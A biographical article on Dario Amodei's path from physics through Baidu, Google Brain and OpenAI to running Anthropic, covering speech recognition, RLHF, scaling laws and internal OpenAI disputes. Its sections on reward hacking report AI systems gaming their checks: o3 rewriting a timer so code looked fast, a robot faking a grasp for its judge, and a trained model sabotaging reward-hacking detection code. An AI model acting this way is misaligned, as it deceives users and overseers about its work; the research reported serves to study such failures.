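# Dario Amodei: career before Anthropic and role as chief executive

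## How did Dario Amodei get from physics to AI safety research?

Dario Amodei is an American AI researcher and the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He founded it in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five other people, and on 19 November 2026 its shares began trading on the Nasdaq at a valuation above $1.5 trillion, according to ABC News' *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* (2026). Amodei started out in physics, earned a doctorate in biophysics, and took his first job in AI in 2014, at 31.

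Nearly all of his work since then concerns neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. A speech recognition network, for example, takes a recording, passes it through layers of arithmetic, and produces a guess at the transcript. The guesses are worthless at first. During training, a separate procedure compares each guess with the right answer, works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. After millions of examples the guesses become good, without anyone having written rules for what each word sounds like. The amount of calculation this takes, called compute, grows with the number of parameters and the amount of data. Anyone building such a system therefore has to ask how much a larger network or more data will improve it. Amodei encountered that question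 in his first job in the field.

### Physics, then biology

Amodei entered Caltech in 2001, transferred to Stanford in 2004 and graduated in physics in 2006. He did his doctorate at Princeton, where he worked on nerve cells. *Dario Amodei, PhD*, a profile by the Hertz Foundation, the charity whose fellowship he held, lists two lines of doctoral research: models of neural circuits that use statistical mechanics, and new devices for recording electrical activity inside and outside cells. Statistical mechanics derives the behaviour of a whole from the interactions of its many parts, as when physicists derive the pressure of a gas from the motion of its molecules. Doing the same for a patch of nervous tissue requires recordings from many cells at once, so the two lines of research were connected. His thesis, *Network-Scale Electrophysiology: Measuring and Understanding the Collective Behavior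 of Neural Circuits*, won the foundation's prize in 2011.

In an interview with the venture capital firm a16z, Amodei said that he moved from physics to neuroscience because it was the closest thing to an intelligence that he could actually study. There is also a personal reason. His father died in 2006 after years with hepatitis C, at a time when treatment cured only 40 to 50 per cent of patients. 凤凰网's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a New York Times profile, ties the change of field to that loss and mentions that Amodei talked about it again in a 2025 interview. His doctorate fits the intellectual reason, but his next job fits the personal one better. As a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford's medical school, he used mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, to study the proteins in cells and look for chemical signs of cancer.

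The move to AI has a simpler explanation. In August 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, asked how Amodei's views had formed. Amodei answered that he had always wanted to study intelligence but that AI had not seemed to work. Then came AlexNet, a neural network that in 2012 recognised objects in photographs far better than its rivals. (Amodei told a16z that he noticed it near the end of graduate school. The dates suggest that he was already at Stanford.)

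He had been reading about machine intelligence for much longer. Estadão's *Quem é Dario Amodei, o CEO da Anthropic*, a Portuguese translation of the same New York Times profile, opens in 2007 with Amodei telling a visiting school friend about *The Singularity Is Near*, in which the computer scientist Ray Kurzweil predicts that AI will overtake the human brain. He was also reading Overcoming Bias, a blog central to the rationalist movement, whose members try to reason dispassionately about everything and often worry that AI could destroy humanity. The friend remembers him as obsessed, but Amodei told Patel that when he read Kurzweil and the rationalist writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in those years, it all looked far away. The two memories may not conflict. According to 凤凰网, Amodei guessed at the time that machines would pass humans before 2040, which is soon for such a large change but still a long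 way off for a student choosing a research topic.

The other influence was effective altruism, which tries to do the most good per dollar and to measure it. Amodei took part in the forums of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and in 2010 he posted there about how he had decided where to give $10,000. One candidate treated tuberculosis, at an estimated $150 to $750 per death averted. The other, VillageReach, improved vaccine delivery in Africa at about $545 per infant death averted. 凤凰网 reports that Amodei chose VillageReach because there were too many agencies between a donation to the tuberculosis programme and its effect for him to see what the money did. He has since said that he is not an effective altruist, though he shares some of the movement's ideas. The same preference for traceable results appears in his first paper on AI safety.

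### Baidu and Deep Speech 2

From November 2014 to October 2015, Amodei worked in Silicon Valley for Baidu, the Chinese search company, in a speech recognition group under the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) described the resulting system that December. Amodei's name comes first of thirty-four because the list is alphabetical, so the common citation "Amodei et al." does not reflect who did what.

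Speech recognisers of the time were made of several parts. One part turned sound into features that engineers had designed, another matched those features to speech sounds, and others held the pronunciations of words or adjusted the system to a particular speaker. Engineers tuned each part separately and had to redo much of this work for each new language.

Deep Speech 2 replaced most of this with a single neural network. The network receives a recording as a spectrogram, a grid giving the power of the sound at each frequency in each short slice of time. The first layers scan small patches of the grid for local patterns. The recurrent layers that follow, seven in the best English version, pass information both forwards and backwards along the recording, so the prediction at any moment can draw on the sounds around it. In the basic English version, the last layer gives a probability at every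 time step for each letter of the alphabet, a space, an apostrophe and a "blank".

The blank solves a problem with the training data. Each recording comes with a transcript, but nothing marks where in the recording a given letter falls. There are a great many ways to spread the letters c, a and t over a hundred slices of time, with repeats and blanks in between. A training rule by the name of connectionist temporal classification adds up the probabilities of all of them:

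loss = −log (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …)

Each p is the probability of one such alignment, which is the product of the network's probabilities at every time step. Lowering the loss makes the correct transcript more probable without anyone having to mark which time steps its letters belong to.

The group called the design "end-to-end", a slight exaggeration because the system kept one separate part, a table of common word sequences compiled from 250 million lines of web text. The system chose its final text by weighing the network's output against the table. On Baidu's English development set, adding the table cut a nine-layer network's word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words, from 14.93 to 9.52 per cent.

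Mandarin was the real test of the approach because it shares so little with English. The group enlarged the last layer to about 6,000 outputs, mostly Chinese characters, and replaced the table of word sequences with one of character sequences. They didn't build a pronunciation dictionary or a component for tones. With 9,400 hours of Mandarin recordings, the system transcribed 100 short voice queries with an error rate of 3.7 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent for five people working together. In English, the system beat paid human transcribers on three of four sets of clearly read speech, but on recordings from real noisy places such as buses and cafés it got 21.79 per cent of words wrong, compared with 11.84 per cent for the humans.

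In the experiment most relevant to Amodei's later career, the group trained the same 68-million-parameter model design on random samples of the English data, from 1 per cent to all of it, and recorded the error rates on ordinary and noisy speech.

| Hours of training data | Word error, ordinary speech (%) | Word error, noisy speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23 | 50.97 |
| 1,200 | 13.80 | 22.99 |
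| 2,400 | 11.65 | 20.41 |
| 6,000 | 9.51 | 15.90 |
| 12,000 | 8.46 | 13.59 |

As the data grows from 1,200 to 12,000 hours, the error on ordinary speech falls from 13.80 to 8.46 per cent, a 39 per cent reduction. On noisy speech the reduction is 41 per cent. Amodei and colleagues summarised this as a fall of about 40 per cent for every tenfold increase in data and called it a power law, a relation of the form error = k × hours⁻ᵃ, in which each tenfold increase in data divides the error by the same factor. The table only roughly supports that, because the error on ordinary speech drops by 53 per cent from 120 to 1,200 hours, so the gain per tenfold step was already shrinking. But the gain was still large at 12,000 hours, and the error showed no sign of reaching a minimum. A bigger network also helped. In one family of designs, going from 18 million to 100 million parameters cut the error from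 10.59 to 7.78 per cent.

Training one full-size network would have taken three to six weeks on a single graphics processor. Baidu's engineers wrote their own software to split the work across eight or sixteen processors, which cut the training time to three to five days and made it practical to try so many variants.

In 2023, Amodei told Patel that he had been lucky in the assignment. Academic researchers needed a clever new idea to make their mark, whereas he only had to build the best speech recogniser he could, and he had plenty of data and processors. He tried simple changes, such as adding layers or training for longer, and saw the same steady improvement each time. At first he assumed this was specific to speech. Shortly afterwards he met Ilya Sutskever, who would later help to found OpenAI, and Sutskever told him that the models "just want to learn". Amodei took this to mean that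 the pattern was general. He said he became convinced gradually between 2014 and 2017, as he saw the same pattern in video games and robotics.

Amodei recalled this eight years later, and his company depends on its being right. The table of error rates is good evidence that the observation dates from 2015. It is also evidence that others shared it. Baidu's first Deep Speech paper, from December 2014, already had "scaling up" in its subtitle, and Amodei was not one of its eleven authors. If he saw something his colleagues missed, it was how far the pattern might extend beyond speech, but the evidence for that is mostly his own word. At OpenAI, he and others turned the pattern into formulas called scaling laws.

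### Google Brain and the cleaning robot

According to 凤凰网, Gregory Diamos, a colleague at Baidu, remembers Amodei working through the night. Diamos also recalls him warning people around 2015 that AI might soon match or pass the human brain, and that its developers had to take the risk of losing control of it seriously. In late 2015 Amodei moved to Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories, where he stayed for about a year and turned this concern into a research programme.

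*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed five problems that researchers could start working on immediately. Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, and their co-authors were Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI. According to a note in the paper, Amodei and Olah contributed equally. The pages on oversight draw heavily on an earlier essay by Christiano.

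"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, which it defines as cases where a designer has a certain task in mind but the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. Most of the examples involve reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more of it. The running example is an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

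Suppose its designers reward the robot for moving a box across the room, and a vase stands in the way. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. This is a negative side effect. Penalising broken vases would not solve the problem, because an office contains too many other things to break. One proposed remedy is a general penalty for changing the environment, but this is hard to define. If the penalty measures how much the room differs from its starting state, the robot has a reason to stop everyone else from moving things. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing. But "doing nothing" also needs careful definition, because a robot that suddenly goes limp while carrying a heavy box can cause harm.

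Reward hacking is when an AI system scores well on its reward measure without doing what its designers wanted. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can shut its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans can make more messes. If designers reward it for using bleach because good cleaning uses bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Amodei and his colleagues listed about ten remedies. One was to make the reward an active opponent, a second system that looks for situations the robot rates highly but a human would rate badly. They acknowledged that this second system would have to be, in some sense, stronger than the robot.

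Sometimes designers know what they want but can't check it often. The true test of a clean office might be a person's opinion after a few hours' careful inspection. A robot in training needs thousands of verdicts, so it gets a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible, which misses dirt under the rug. This problem is called scalable oversight. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested letting the robot see the true verdict on a small share of its attempts and learn which quick checks predict that verdict. As a first experiment, the paper proposed simple control tasks with the reward visible in only 10 per cent of trials. A version of the idea, in which a model learns to predict human judgements and then supplies the reward, became reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI.

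A robot can also cause trouble while it is still learning. It should experiment with mopping techniques, but it might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Engineers can forbid a few known disasters by hand, as they usually did in 2016, but that stops working when nobody can list all the disasters. Safe exploration would instead confine the experiments to a region where even the worst outcome is recoverable. For example, a small drone can try almost anything high above the ground because there is time to rescue it.

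The fifth problem is changed conditions, or distributional shift. A robot trained on a factory floor may use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash a pet with soap because it has never encountered one before. This is dangerous because such a system tends to remain just as confident in the new conditions. Some of the six had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings make confident errors on noisy ones. One remedy is to train on many different kinds of data in the hope that the system will also cope with new kinds, and they cited Deep Speech 2 as evidence for this approach.

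### Why the paper was different, and what it left out

In 2016, public discussion of AI accidents was mostly about superintelligence. The best-known text was Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about machines that are far more capable than people and pursue a badly chosen goal. Organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied the question in a largely philosophical way. Amodei and his colleagues adopted several of these ideas, including reward hacking, but they thought that extreme scenarios led to imprecise speculation and that people could see the problem without them. In their 2016 paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", almost every section on a problem ends with experiments that a graduate student could have run that year. They also expected the same work to be useful whether the risks turned out to be near or distant, small or large, though they gave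 little argument for this.

They argued that these failures have common causes that no designer's competence can remove. This was their answer to sceptics who might blame a robot with its eyes shut on a careless designer and propose hiring a better one. A robot never observes the state of the office itself, only what its sensors report, so any reward has to rest on an imperfect proxy. And a proxy that tracks the goal well in ordinary use tends to stop tracking it under strong optimisation, which economists know as Goodhart's law.

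*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later criticised the 2016 paper from the opposite direction. It matches three of the five problems to real cases and looks for what the existing frameworks do not adequately address. The 2016 paper limited its scope on purpose, naming fairness, privacy, security and misuse as neighbouring problems and leaving them to others, which partly answers the criticism. But its definition of an accident depends on what the designer intended. If the designer's aim was itself bad for the people affected, and the system carried it out perfectly, the harm was not an accident by this definition, and the five problems do not cover it.

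### Reward hacking since 2016

Both papers are now dated. Other designs replaced the recurrent networks of Deep Speech 2 within a few years, and in 2016 the stock example of reward hacking was a program exploiting a glitch in a video game. Amodei and colleagues correctly predicted that reward hacking would become more common as systems and their surroundings grew more complex.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, described the change in June 2025 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. In one task, the testers asked o3, an OpenAI model, to make a program run faster. In some attempts, it rewrote the timer so that the program always appeared fast. When the testers then asked o3 whether the user had intended this, it answered no all ten times. This is hard to reconcile with the careless-designer view, because the testers were specialists and the model's answers suggest that it had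 the information needed to tell the trick from the task.

A more troubling result came from Anthropic itself. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the code in 12 per cent of attempts. The 2016 paper treats a hacked reward as a local fault, such as a dirty office that looks clean, and does not warn that the habit might spread to unrelated work. It also does not list one of the remedies that worked, which was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model went on cheating, but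 the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

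## What did Amodei do at OpenAI, and what led to the departure?

Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016, when it was a small non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, less than a year old. Its founders included Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk, who supplied most of the money. Brockman had tried and failed to recruit Amodei for the founding team in 2015. Amodei's first title was "Team Lead for AI Safety", according to a Business Insider timeline summarised on Longterm Wiki. According to a Wall Street Journal article of March 2026, republished by To Vima, he later became research director, and in November 2019 Altman emailed the board about his promotion to vice president of research. OpenAI confirmed the last title on 29 December 2020, when it announced that Amodei was leaving "after nearly five years", although he had been there closer to four and a half.

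### Learning from comparisons

Amodei's first important project at OpenAI addressed scalable oversight, the problem from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" of training a system whose work people can check only occasionally. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a joint paper with DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, is the basis of modern RLHF. Amodei wrote it with Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg.

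Suppose someone wants a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. Writing a formula that rewards good backflips is awkward, but almost anyone can recognise one. So the system shows a person two clips of the robot, each a second or two long, and asks which is closer to a backflip. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from the answers. It gives a number to every moment of a clip, and adding these up gives a total R for the clip. The totals for clips A and B then yield a prediction of the person's choice:

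probability that the person prefers A = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If the totals are 3 and 1, the formula gives A an 88 per cent chance of being chosen. Training hardly changes the reward model if the person chooses A, but changes it a lot if the person chooses B, because the prediction was badly wrong. Meanwhile, the robot practises by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the reward model's numbers as its reward, and its new attempts supply new clips to compare. To avoid wasting questions, the group trained several reward models at once and mostly asked people about pairs on which the models' predictions differed.

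The backflip took about 900 comparisons, less than an hour of one person's time. On a set of standard robot tasks, 700 comparisons produced results close to those of robots trained on the true reward. On most Atari games, a system trained with 5,500 comparisons did worse than one trained on the score, but it did better in the driving game *Enduro* because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car.

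Reward hacking persisted. OpenAI reported that a simulated robot meant to grasp an object learned to fool the person judging it by putting its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The reward model also had to keep learning from new clips. When the group trained it only on early ones, an agent playing *Pong* learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

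### GPT-2 and its staged release

Amodei became prominent at OpenAI through research on language models that others had started. In June 2018 Alec Radford and three colleagues, not including Amodei, published the first GPT, a network that learned to predict the next piece of a text and could then, with some further training, do other language tasks. Amodei already had a theory of why such a model might improve. In 2017 he had written a 26-page internal essay, "Big Blob of Compute", arguing that machine intelligence is essentially a matter of scale, according to 龙, in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese report on an article that the journalist Kevin Roose published in The Atlantic in September 2026.

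GPT-2 followed in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and its training text came from about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The researchers did not train it on particular tasks. To get a summary, they pasted in an article and added "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read"), which a summary was likely to follow. The summaries were poor, but the model had learned the task from ordinary web pages.

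OpenAI at first published only a small version with 124 million parameters, citing the risk that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation or spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one on 5 November 2019, by which time it had found "no strong evidence of misuse". In a survey by Cornell University researchers, the two largest versions had scored similarly for believability, at 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10. Withholding the full model had limited effect anyway, since two Brown University graduate students had released a copy of similar size that August.

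From 2018, Amodei urged similar caution inside OpenAI, pressing it to review papers before publication for "information hazards", meaning knowledge that is dangerous merely because others have it. The Information reported this in an August 2026 article, which Z Finance translated into Chinese as *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). Some colleagues found GPT-2 primitive, but Amodei later said on a podcast that it had alarmed him and that he had not known whether he was crazy or prescient.

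### The scaling laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020) turned the pattern from Amodei's Baidu days into formulas. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and eight colleagues, Amodei among them, trained language models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and measured each one's loss. The loss here is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. When data and training time are plentiful, the loss depends on the number of parameters N as follows:

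L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the fraction in brackets is about 58,700, and raising it to the power 0.076 gives a loss of 2.30. With 15 billion parameters, the loss falls to 1.93, which means the probability the model typically assigns to the correct next piece of text rises from about 10 to about 14 per cent. Every further tenfold increase cuts the loss by the same 16 per cent. The gain is small for ten times the parameters, but it is predictable, so a laboratory can estimate how much a model will improve before paying to train it. The figure for 15 billion parameters is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the study had 1.5 billion. The formula also describes only prediction error, so it can't be used to predict the size at which a model will learn to add or to write a working program.

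Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that someone with ten times the compute make the model about 5.4 times larger but use only about 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that this was wrong and that model and data should grow equally, by a little over three times each. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion pieces of training text, outperformed DeepMind's Gopher, which was four times larger and had used the same compute on far less text. Hoffmann's group attributed the error to how Kaplan's group had lowered the learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training. Tomer Porian and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation and found that the learning rate schedule mattered little. They traced the error to other details, including that Kaplan's group had left the last layer out of its compute count. The power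 law itself still held, but several very large models of 2020 and 2021, including GPT-3, were trained on too little text for their size.

### GPT-3

OpenAI used GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* in May 2020, to test whether language models would keep improving as they got larger. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and a very similar design.

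The title refers to the larger model's ability to do a new task from examples in its prompt. Teaching a network a new task usually meant training it on thousands of labelled cases, which changed its parameters. In few-shot learning, the user instead writes some solved cases into the prompt, typically between ten and a hundred, followed by an unsolved one, and the parameters don't change. The model continues the text, and the most likely continuation is an answer in the same pattern.

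Arithmetic shows the effect clearly. Given examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right in a test of 2,000 problems, and 80 per cent of three-digit ones. The next-largest model in the study, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half of the two-digit additions right. To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, the researchers searched its training text for the three-digit addition problems and found only 17 of the 2,000. But GPT-3 got less than 10 per cent of five-digit additions right, so whatever method it had learned was not the one taught in schools. The scaling laws predicted the smooth fall in loss as models grew, but not the jump in addition between these two models.

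### Who should get the credit?

The order of names on a machine learning paper gives a first indication of who did what. The people who did most of the work are usually listed first, and the senior person who supervised it is usually listed last.

| Work | Named first | Amodei's place |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences, 2017 | Christiano | Last of six |
| GPT, 2018 | Radford | Not an author |
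| GPT-2, 2019 | Radford and Jeffrey Wu, equally | Fifth of six, equal with Sutskever |
| Scaling laws, 2020 | Kaplan and McCandlish, equally | Last of ten |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Brown and three others, equally | Last of thirty-one |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Long Ouyang | Not an author |

Two of these papers also describe individual contributions. According to the scaling laws paper, Kaplan and McCandlish "led the research" and Amodei "provided guidance throughout the project". The GPT-3 statement credits Amodei with a much larger role. It lists him among the people who built the training system and ran the pretraining experiments, and ends by saying he "designed and led the research". It also credits Radford with first showing few-shot learning in language models, and Kaplan and McCandlish with predicting that a giant model would keep improving.

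The biographies that appeared after he left are less careful. His personal website, *Dario Amodei*, calls him "the co-inventor" of RLHF and says he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The claim about GPT-3 is right, but the one about GPT-2 is more doubtful, because To Vima reports that his sister Daniela led the language project jointly with Radford. Amodei was one of six authors on the RLHF paper, which says it follows the same basic approach as earlier work by Riad Akrour and colleagues, who had trained much simpler systems on human preferences in 2012 and 2014. It would be fair to call him a co-inventor of the version that works with large neural networks.

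On its page *Dario Amodei*, the World Economic Forum also says he "pioneered AI scaling laws" and calls him "co-creator of ChatGPT". He should share credit for the scaling laws with Kaplan, McCandlish and a Baidu group that included his former colleague Gregory Diamos. In 2017 that group had already published power laws for translation, language, images and speech.

The ChatGPT claim is wrong if taken literally, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost two years after Amodei left. ChatGPT was built on GPT-3's successors and RLHF. Before leaving, Amodei had helped combine language models with RLHF. He co-authored a 2020 paper in which a model trained on human preferences wrote better summaries than a model ten times its size trained without them. InstructGPT, which turned this work into an assistant, came later. Reuters, in a story carried as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*,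 more accurately describes him as one of the people responsible for the core technology. According to four unnamed people in the same story, Altman had ChatGPT rushed out because he had heard that Amodei's new company, Anthropic, was building a chatbot.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Dario Amodei* doesn't mention the inventions but credits him with setting OpenAI's "overall research direction". In its departure notice, OpenAI said he did this jointly with Sutskever. The difference matters because the company's leaders fought about, among other things, who directed the research and who got the recognition for it.

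### The fights inside OpenAI

Most public information about those fights comes from articles published in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to list on the stock market first. Most of the sources are unnamed, and many work or used to work for one of the two companies. A few emails and named witnesses provide more reliable evidence.

The trouble began in 2017, when Brockman and Sutskever, at Musk's request, listed what every employee had contributed, and between 10 and 20 per cent of the staff of about 60 lost their jobs. To Vima reports that Amodei thought this was needlessly cruel.

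That autumn OpenAI needed a new source of money, and its leaders discussed what insiders called the "Countries Plan". Brockman and Sutskever reportedly proposed an auction in which governments would bid for rights to OpenAI's future artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They reasoned that governments would eventually take over such technology anyway. Five unnamed people described the plan to Roose, but OpenAI told him that it had only briefly considered becoming an international project and had never considered selling AGI to any country. The best evidence for the plan is an email that Amodei sent to Brockman, Sutskever and others in December 2017, warning that it would worsen an arms race and damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. The email suggests that someone had made the proposal, but it doesn't show how close OpenAI came to acting on it. Amodei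 thought that selling AGI to Russia or China would be close to treason, and he considered resigning.

According to To Vima, Amodei stayed at OpenAI after Musk left in early 2018 because Altman promised him that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Amodei then found out that Altman had told the two men they could fire him if he did a bad job. In To Vima's account, this is when Amodei began to distrust Altman, though his quarrel with Brockman was older.

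Seven people who worked with Amodei told The Information that he kept trying to gain more control over the technology, according to Z Finance. In 2018 he proposed requiring any company or government that wanted access to OpenAI's AGI to respect democracy and human rights. Other managers rejected the idea because they did not think OpenAI could judge who qualified. Two people said his teams made much of their code and many of their Slack channels private, although everyone at the company had previously been able to see everything. One former executive compared the safety team to a priesthood and said its worries about GPT-3, which OpenAI had not yet trained, held up a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for months in 2019.

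In December 2018 Joshua Achiam, a researcher, went to Altman to object to the idea of Amodei becoming OpenAI's chief ethics officer. Achiam, one of the few critics to be named, made the serious point that somebody who runs the research should not also decide whether it follows the rules. He wanted people with different views involved, ideally some from outside. 凤凰网, retelling the New York Times profile of November 2026, adds that Amodei argued with Achiam face to face and insisted, in a raised voice, that nobody was better suited to the job.

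The worst fight was over the GPT project, which Brockman wanted to join. Two unnamed people told the Times that Amodei repeatedly threatened to quit unless Altman kept Brockman out. Daniela Amodei offered to step down as the project's joint leader rather than accept him. At a staff meeting, Dario Amodei said one of his reasons for opposing Brockman was that Radford did not want to work with him. Radford was mortified that his preferences were being used in a fight between executives. Brockman did not join the project.

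Amodei's 2019 promotion was partly meant to settle a conflict within OpenAI's leadership. Altman told the board in an email that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". A few months later, according to To Vima, Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela of getting colleagues to send the board complaints about him, and named another executive as his source. Daniela called in the executive, who said she knew nothing about it. Altman then denied having said it, and the siblings started shouting.

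Amodei had begun to keep a record of occasions when he believed Altman had misled him. During GPT-3's private trial, for instance, he asked for the list of approved customers, and later said he had found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned. Another dispute concerned OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with a safer project that gets close to AGI first and to help it instead. By one account, Amodei insisted during talks with Microsoft that it must have no veto over a future takeover of OpenAI, because a takeover was the most likely way to keep that commitment.

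### Why did he leave?

In *Anthropic AI*, a page of research notes, Matuschak quotes an early press explanation from two unnamed people, who linked the split to differences over OpenAI's direction after the Microsoft investment. In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said it was false that he had left because of the Microsoft deal or because he opposed selling products, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3. His concern was how a company commercialises AI, and whether its leaders could be trusted to handle powerful AI carefully. He said it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision when he could carry out his own.

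OpenAI's leaders have said less about the departure. In a friendly notice in December 2020, OpenAI thanked Amodei for his work and said that he and some colleagues were planning a project with less product development and more research. Sutskever gave a harsher account under oath in October 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Lawyers questioned him about a memo he had written for OpenAI's directors in 2023. According to the memo, Amodei had wanted to run all of the company's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever said he had faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting those conditions.

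To Vima reports that late in 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay at OpenAI. Amodei replied that he would have to report directly to the board, not to Altman, and that he could not work with Brockman.

The evidence suggests that Amodei did not separate safety from power. The 2017 email and the dispute over the charter were about what OpenAI would do with AGI, and he gained nothing personally from either. Equal publicity with Brockman is harder to describe as a safety measure. But if he believed that AGI was coming and that the people in charge were dishonest, he had a safety reason to want control, which would look like ambition to outsiders. Achiam's objection applies whatever Amodei's motives were.

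In a memo written during his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei distinguished "market" companies, which try to do good by selling products, from "public-good" companies, which study AI's dangers and try to address them. He put OpenAI in the first group and thought the ideal was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market. This supports his claim that he did not oppose commerce itself, but it also shows that the dispute was partly about how much of it there should be.

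By then his group had a private Slack channel where they discussed whom to hire, where to find money and how many processors they would need. They called the negotiations with OpenAI "The Divorce", according to 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), another Chinese summary of Roose's article. The two sides bargained over how many employees could leave, how long each side would agree not to poach the other's staff, whether those leaving could take internal research with them, and whether the two sides could criticise each other in public. Amodei and six others announced their departure at a company-wide video meeting in December 2020. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy and one of the seven, had just typed "I love you all" into the chat when his screen went black, because OpenAI had removed all seven from the call and locked their laptops.

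## What does Amodei decide as Anthropic's chief executive, and who can overrule it?

Amodei founded Anthropic early in 2021 with six former OpenAI colleagues: his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. He became chief executive and Daniela became president. The press often calls Ben Mann, who has worked there since January 2021, a co-founder, but he has no part in the special voting power that the seven now share. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the company still considers it fair to call him a co-founder.

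Anthropic's first outside funding round, in May 2021, raised $124 million. In November 2026 the company raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares were priced at $83 in the offering and opened at $111.50 on 19 November, which briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. Revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion. About half of that came in the third quarter, based on the $16.8 billion figure that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But Anthropic has also committed to spend $900.9 billion on infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments*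 (2026). That is 27 times its nine-month revenue, which makes it hard for the company to hold back a product.

By the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a small company, had a working version of Claude. It did not release it then, partly for fear of speeding up a race between laboratories. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 and within days approached Amodei about replacing him and merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Reuters reported that Amodei declined both proposals. But Sutskever, who was then an OpenAI director, testified in October 2025 that he did not know which side had made contact first, and that the merger proposal lapsed because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised.

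### One direct report

At Anthropic, Amodei reports directly to the board, as he had wanted to at OpenAI. He has handed most of the managing to his sister, Daniela. His only direct report is his chief of staff, and every other senior executive reports to Daniela. Amodei told Bloomberg the arrangement was "incredibly freeing", according to Fore (2026), in *Dario Amodei only has 1 direct report, his chief of staff*. The average chief executive manages about ten people, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia manages about sixty.

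Eric Lee, who teaches management at Texas A&M University, told Fore that Anthropic probably has a simpler top team than Nvidia and so can manage with one direct report. That is only part of the explanation, because Daniela Amodei also settles disputes and sets priorities for the managers of Anthropic's staff, who numbered 2,300 at the end of 2025. Her brother insists that he works at least as much as she does, and gave his negotiations with the Pentagon as an example of what he does instead.

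He also works on strategy, the direction of research and long public essays, but culture is the only activity for which he has given a figure. In February 2026 he told Patel that it takes up a third of his time, perhaps 40 per cent. He said that with about 2,500 people at Anthropic, he could no longer be involved in every detail of training models and launching products, so making sure people worked well together was a better use of his time.

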